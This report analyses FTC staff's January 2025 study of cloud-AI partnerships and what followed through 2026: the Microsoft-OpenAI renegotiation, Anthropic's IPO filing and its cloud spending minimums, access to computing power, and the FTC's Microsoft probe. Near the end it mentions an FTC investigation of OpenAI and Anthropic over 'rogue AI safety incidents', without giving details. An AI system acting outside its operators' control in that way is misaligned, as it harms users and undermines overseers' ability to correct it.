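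Her question is still fair, and the FTC may not have needed a new study to answer it. Its January 2024 orders had required the companies to hand over every agreement behind the three partnerships, so staff could have searched those agreements for terms about speech. Holyoak did not say whether anyone had.

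## The partnerships and FTC policy after January 2025

Early readers disagreed about whether the report would lead to anything. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), published a week after the report's release, predicted that the FTC's incoming Republican majority would look harder at AI. Holyoak and Ferguson had rejected the chapter on competition, but both had also criticised Big Tech, and the law firm's lawyers thought that criticism better indicated what the FTC would do next. They doubted that the report itself could support a case, because staff had included so many caveats.

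In the study, FTC staff found contract terms and internal documents that nobody outside the companies had seen. They did not find proof of harm, but they had not done the kind of analysis that could prove it. Steidler, of the Lexington Institute, a think tank, therefore went too far in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* by writing that the study had found nothing.

Steidler's evidence that competition was healthy is also weak. One example was Google's plan to have 500 million people using its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025, but Google is one of the three cloud providers, so this shows only that the large companies compete with each other. The other was the $178 billion in venture funding that US companies raised in 2024. That figure seems to cover startups of every kind and doesn't show how much of the money AI startups passed on to cloud providers.

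Events since then are a better test of staff's three concerns, which were switching costs, access to computing power and sensitive information.

### Microsoft gives up its exclusive rights

On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and products, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud provider. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft has stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI.

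Microsoft kept some privileges. It is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* says new products will ship first on Azure unless Azure does not support their requirements. This resembles the parity term that kept at least one developer from launching models first on its own service.

OpenAI already had deals to buy computing power from Amazon and Google before the April announcement, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The Amazon contract was worth $38 billion, and in February 2026 OpenAI expanded it by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn. Amazon agreed at the same time to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

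Microsoft's exclusive rights obstructed the Amazon deal. They were due to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. According to a second article on index.vn, this left the Amazon agreement in legal doubt until Microsoft relented in April. That month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's ability to reach business customers.

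Both sides of the January 2025 dispute can cite this episode. Staff had warned about exclusivity terms, and one such term put a $50 billion deal in doubt. A sceptic can reply that Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated the term away within fifteen months of the report, without a court order. But OpenAI had Amazon's financial backing when it renegotiated, and a smaller developer would have had less bargaining power. The FTC was also investigating Microsoft's cloud business at the time, which may have made Microsoft more willing to compromise.

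### Anthropic's contracts with three clouds

Anthropic's terms became much clearer in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement (an S-1) describing its finances and main contracts. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to include the minimum it must spend with each cloud provider. The figures below come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

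| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less; it can cancel only for an unremedied material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach by Microsoft, or cancel any block of capacity not yet delivered |

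The FTC's staff had reported that Anthropic promised at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. If Anthropic spreads the new minimums evenly over each contract, it will pay the three providers about $34 billion a year, which is half its annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasted these obligations with those of Anthropic's own customers, who can leave at any time.

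Staff had two concerns about switching costs, and the filing supports only the second. The first was that a partnership might stop a developer from using several clouds at once. Anthropic uses all three, and in a 2026 funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, it called Claude the first leading model available on all of them. The second concern was that a developer might find it too expensive to leave. Anthropic would save little by moving its work away from Google or Amazon before the 2030s, because it would still owe the minimum.

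The partnerships aren't necessarily the cause. Anthropic signed these contracts with three competing sellers, and any customer that wants a supplier to build data centres for it may have to promise to use them. The three minimums also make up only 31% of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. But part of the rest still depends on Google's technology, because Anthropic has agreed with Google and the chip company Broadcom to use five gigawatts of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs.

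Investment and spending have become harder to separate. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, and Google held an option to buy another $10 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can also make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, based on contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing.

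Broadcom, a chip supplier, went further than either cloud provider. It leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes, a form of debt. Anthropic normally owes 9% annual interest on the notes and adds it to the debt each quarter. In effect, Broadcom is lending its customer the money to rent Broadcom's equipment. The arrangement is similar to the circular spending that FTC staff had described between cloud providers and developers.

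### Could other developers get computing power?

The largest AI developers have bought computing power from their rivals' partners, although staff had worried that a cloud provider might limit computing power for its partner's competitors. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, agreed in November 2025 to supply Anthropic. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, agreed to supply OpenAI under contracts worth $138 billion. The providers seem to have preferred a large sale to the chance to weaken a partner's rival.

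This is good evidence against the concern as it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were the two developers that already had partnerships. Their contracts could still leave less capacity for everyone else, even if no provider intended to exclude anyone.

Some developers outside the partnerships did well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had enough computing power to rent some of it to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month according to *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investor newsletter Augment. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that apparently matched ChatGPT "at a fraction of the cost", as Holyoak said in a speech that month. A developer could therefore compete without a partnership of the kind staff studied. We can't learn much from either company about the startups that one provider had been unable to serve in 2023.

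Computing power was still scarce in late 2026. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, which turned an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In late October, Microsoft told investors that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If Anthropic, with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, had to pay this much for capacity at short notice, small startups probably had a harder time. But a general shortage would have this effect even without the partnerships, and staff's evidence in 2025 had the same problem.

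### What cloud providers can still learn

The April 2026 agreement did little to address concerns about sensitive information. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The licence is no longer exclusive, but Microsoft can still use the technology while it builds competing models.

The rights of Amazon and Google are harder to determine. Their formal influence over Anthropic is limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and Amazon has agreed to keep its stake at or below 12%. Neither limit prevents a partner from receiving technical information.

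The terms that matter most here are probably in the cloud contracts. Rijo's list of the 33 documents attached to the filing includes five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and a chip lease, but no contract for cloud services. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity figures tied to Amazon's. Google presumably has to see enough of Anthropic's accounts to know whether Anthropic has met those targets, although some of this information will become public anyway once Anthropic lists its shares.

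The filing's revenue figures strengthen staff's concern about the platforms on which cloud providers rent out models. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through these platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and the companies that run them also sell their own models. Staff had found that at least one provider used sales data from its platform in its business decisions. Nothing public since then shows whether providers have used the data to copy their partners.

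### The FTC under Ferguson

Ferguson inherited an investigation of Microsoft when he became chair. Khan had personally approved a compulsory demand for information after staff spent more than a year interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, according to Fortune (2025). Ferguson called investigating the technology sector his highest priority. He had also backed a January 2025 filing that supported Musk in a lawsuit against OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company.

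The FTC expanded its Microsoft inquiry in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency had sent demands to at least six of Microsoft's competitors, asking about the company's licensing and other practices. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft was illegally monopolising parts of the business computing market with its cloud software and AI products, including its Copilot assistant. Later reporting by The Verge, republished by techyes (2026), suggested that the FTC was especially interested in Microsoft's role in the AI industry and whether the company was shutting out Azure's competitors.

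A case was not guaranteed, and the FTC does not appear to have brought one. In late October 2026, American technology managers were still asking regulators to step in, according to *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026). They said in a survey that they were choosing Azure mainly to avoid extra fees. Their complaint is about switching costs for Microsoft's business customers, not for AI developers.

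The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers were therefore right that Republicans would keep up the pressure on at least one of the three cloud providers. It is less clear whether the January 2025 report contributed to that pressure. The Microsoft investigation began separately in 2024 and is confidential, and the FTC has not said whether its lawyers are using the report.

The FTC's other large AI investigation concerns possible violations of consumer protection law, not limits on competition, and has little to do with the partnerships. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, over the possible dangers of the technology (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents,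 safeguards, marketing and privacy, and it plans to make executives testify (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

Ferguson is no longer the clear advocate of restraint on generative AI that he was when Holyoak quoted him in her statement. He argued for holding back in the Rytr case, and the FTC set aside the Rytr order under his leadership, but by October 2026 he was saying that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's drafts had caused no proven injury and the later investigation concerned actual incidents.

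### What became of the speech proposal

In her statement, Holyoak suggested studying whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers restrict free speech. She repeated the idea two weeks later, on 30 January 2025, in her Miami remarks, *A New Season at the FTC* (Holyoak, 2025). She said it would be "of great interest" whether agreements between companies contained terms, including design requirements, that restricted speech in consumer products. She again gave no example of such an agreement. She also wanted the FTC to examine whether content moderation specialists were working together to influence how AI moderates content.

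On his first day in office, Trump signed an order against federal censorship, which Holyoak thought had already made political pressure on technology companies less likely. One of Ferguson's first acts as chair was to issue a request for information about censorship by those companies.

In Executive Order 14365, Trump directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, applies when developers change an AI model's answers to satisfy state law, according to Inside Privacy (2026). The FTC published a draft on 1 July 2026 and accepted comments until the end of the month.

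The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they would reasonably expect. This could be illegal even if the company was trying to obey a state law, such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. A company might avoid the problem by telling consumers truthfully what its model is designed to do.

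The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, urged the FTC to abandon the draft statement. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the group accused the FTC of falsely treating any effort to reduce discrimination by an AI system as a source of "ideological bias" that makes the system less accurate. In mid-November 2026 the FTC still listed the statement as "proposed".

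The FTC's draft reflects a suspicion Holyoak also held, that governments push AI companies to change what their products say. She had proposed a study partly because of the commitments that companies made to the Biden administration. But the draft concerns what a company tells its customers, while Holyoak had asked what one company requires of another. The FTC has announced no study of the contracts that set those requirements. Anthropic's stock market filing doesn't provide this information either, because its cloud contracts are not on Rijo's list.

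The draft is also somewhat inconsistent with the objections Holyoak and Ferguson had made to staff reports. It begins with what an AI company "might be tempted" to do, the kind of possibility Ferguson had told readers of the AI report to skip. Holyoak had complained in September 2024 that staff's recommendations amounted to regulation, and a cautious company's lawyers can treat a policy statement in much the same way. But the FTC asked for public comment first, which staff had not done with their recommendations.

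### Holyoak's later remarks and departure

The Miami speech was Holyoak's fullest public discussion of the AI report after her statement. She said the report's topics were important and its analysis valuable to policymakers, the FTC and the public. She added only that she might not agree with everything in it, and did not mention her dissent from Section 5.

She also came close to staff's view of the risk, but her remedies were different. She said AI could "be concentrated in the hands of a small number of firms", which could delay or reduce its benefits to consumers, and she wanted the FTC to avoid entrenching the dominant technology companies. She wanted the FTC to study whether regulation, including privacy rules that limit the use of training data, made it harder for new companies to enter the market. She also suggested studying whether rules that let users move their data between services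 could increase competition among AI companies.

Elsewhere in the speech, Holyoak argued that mergers can promote innovation, partly because the hope of selling to a larger company encourages people to start new ones. She did not apply this argument to the AI partnerships, although it would have strengthened her objection to Section 5 of the report.

Holyoak's general position on AI changed little over the following months. At a privacy conference on 22 April 2025, she said that the FTC would keep pursuing fraud and deception that used AI, but warned against "misguided enforcement actions or excessive regulation", as quoted in Law360's *FTC's Holyoak Wants 'Predictable' Regulatory Space For AI* (2025). Her keynote address at the US AI Summit in Washington on 3 June covered how established antitrust principles apply to AI models. In June 2026, the FTC's website listed her as a former commissioner.
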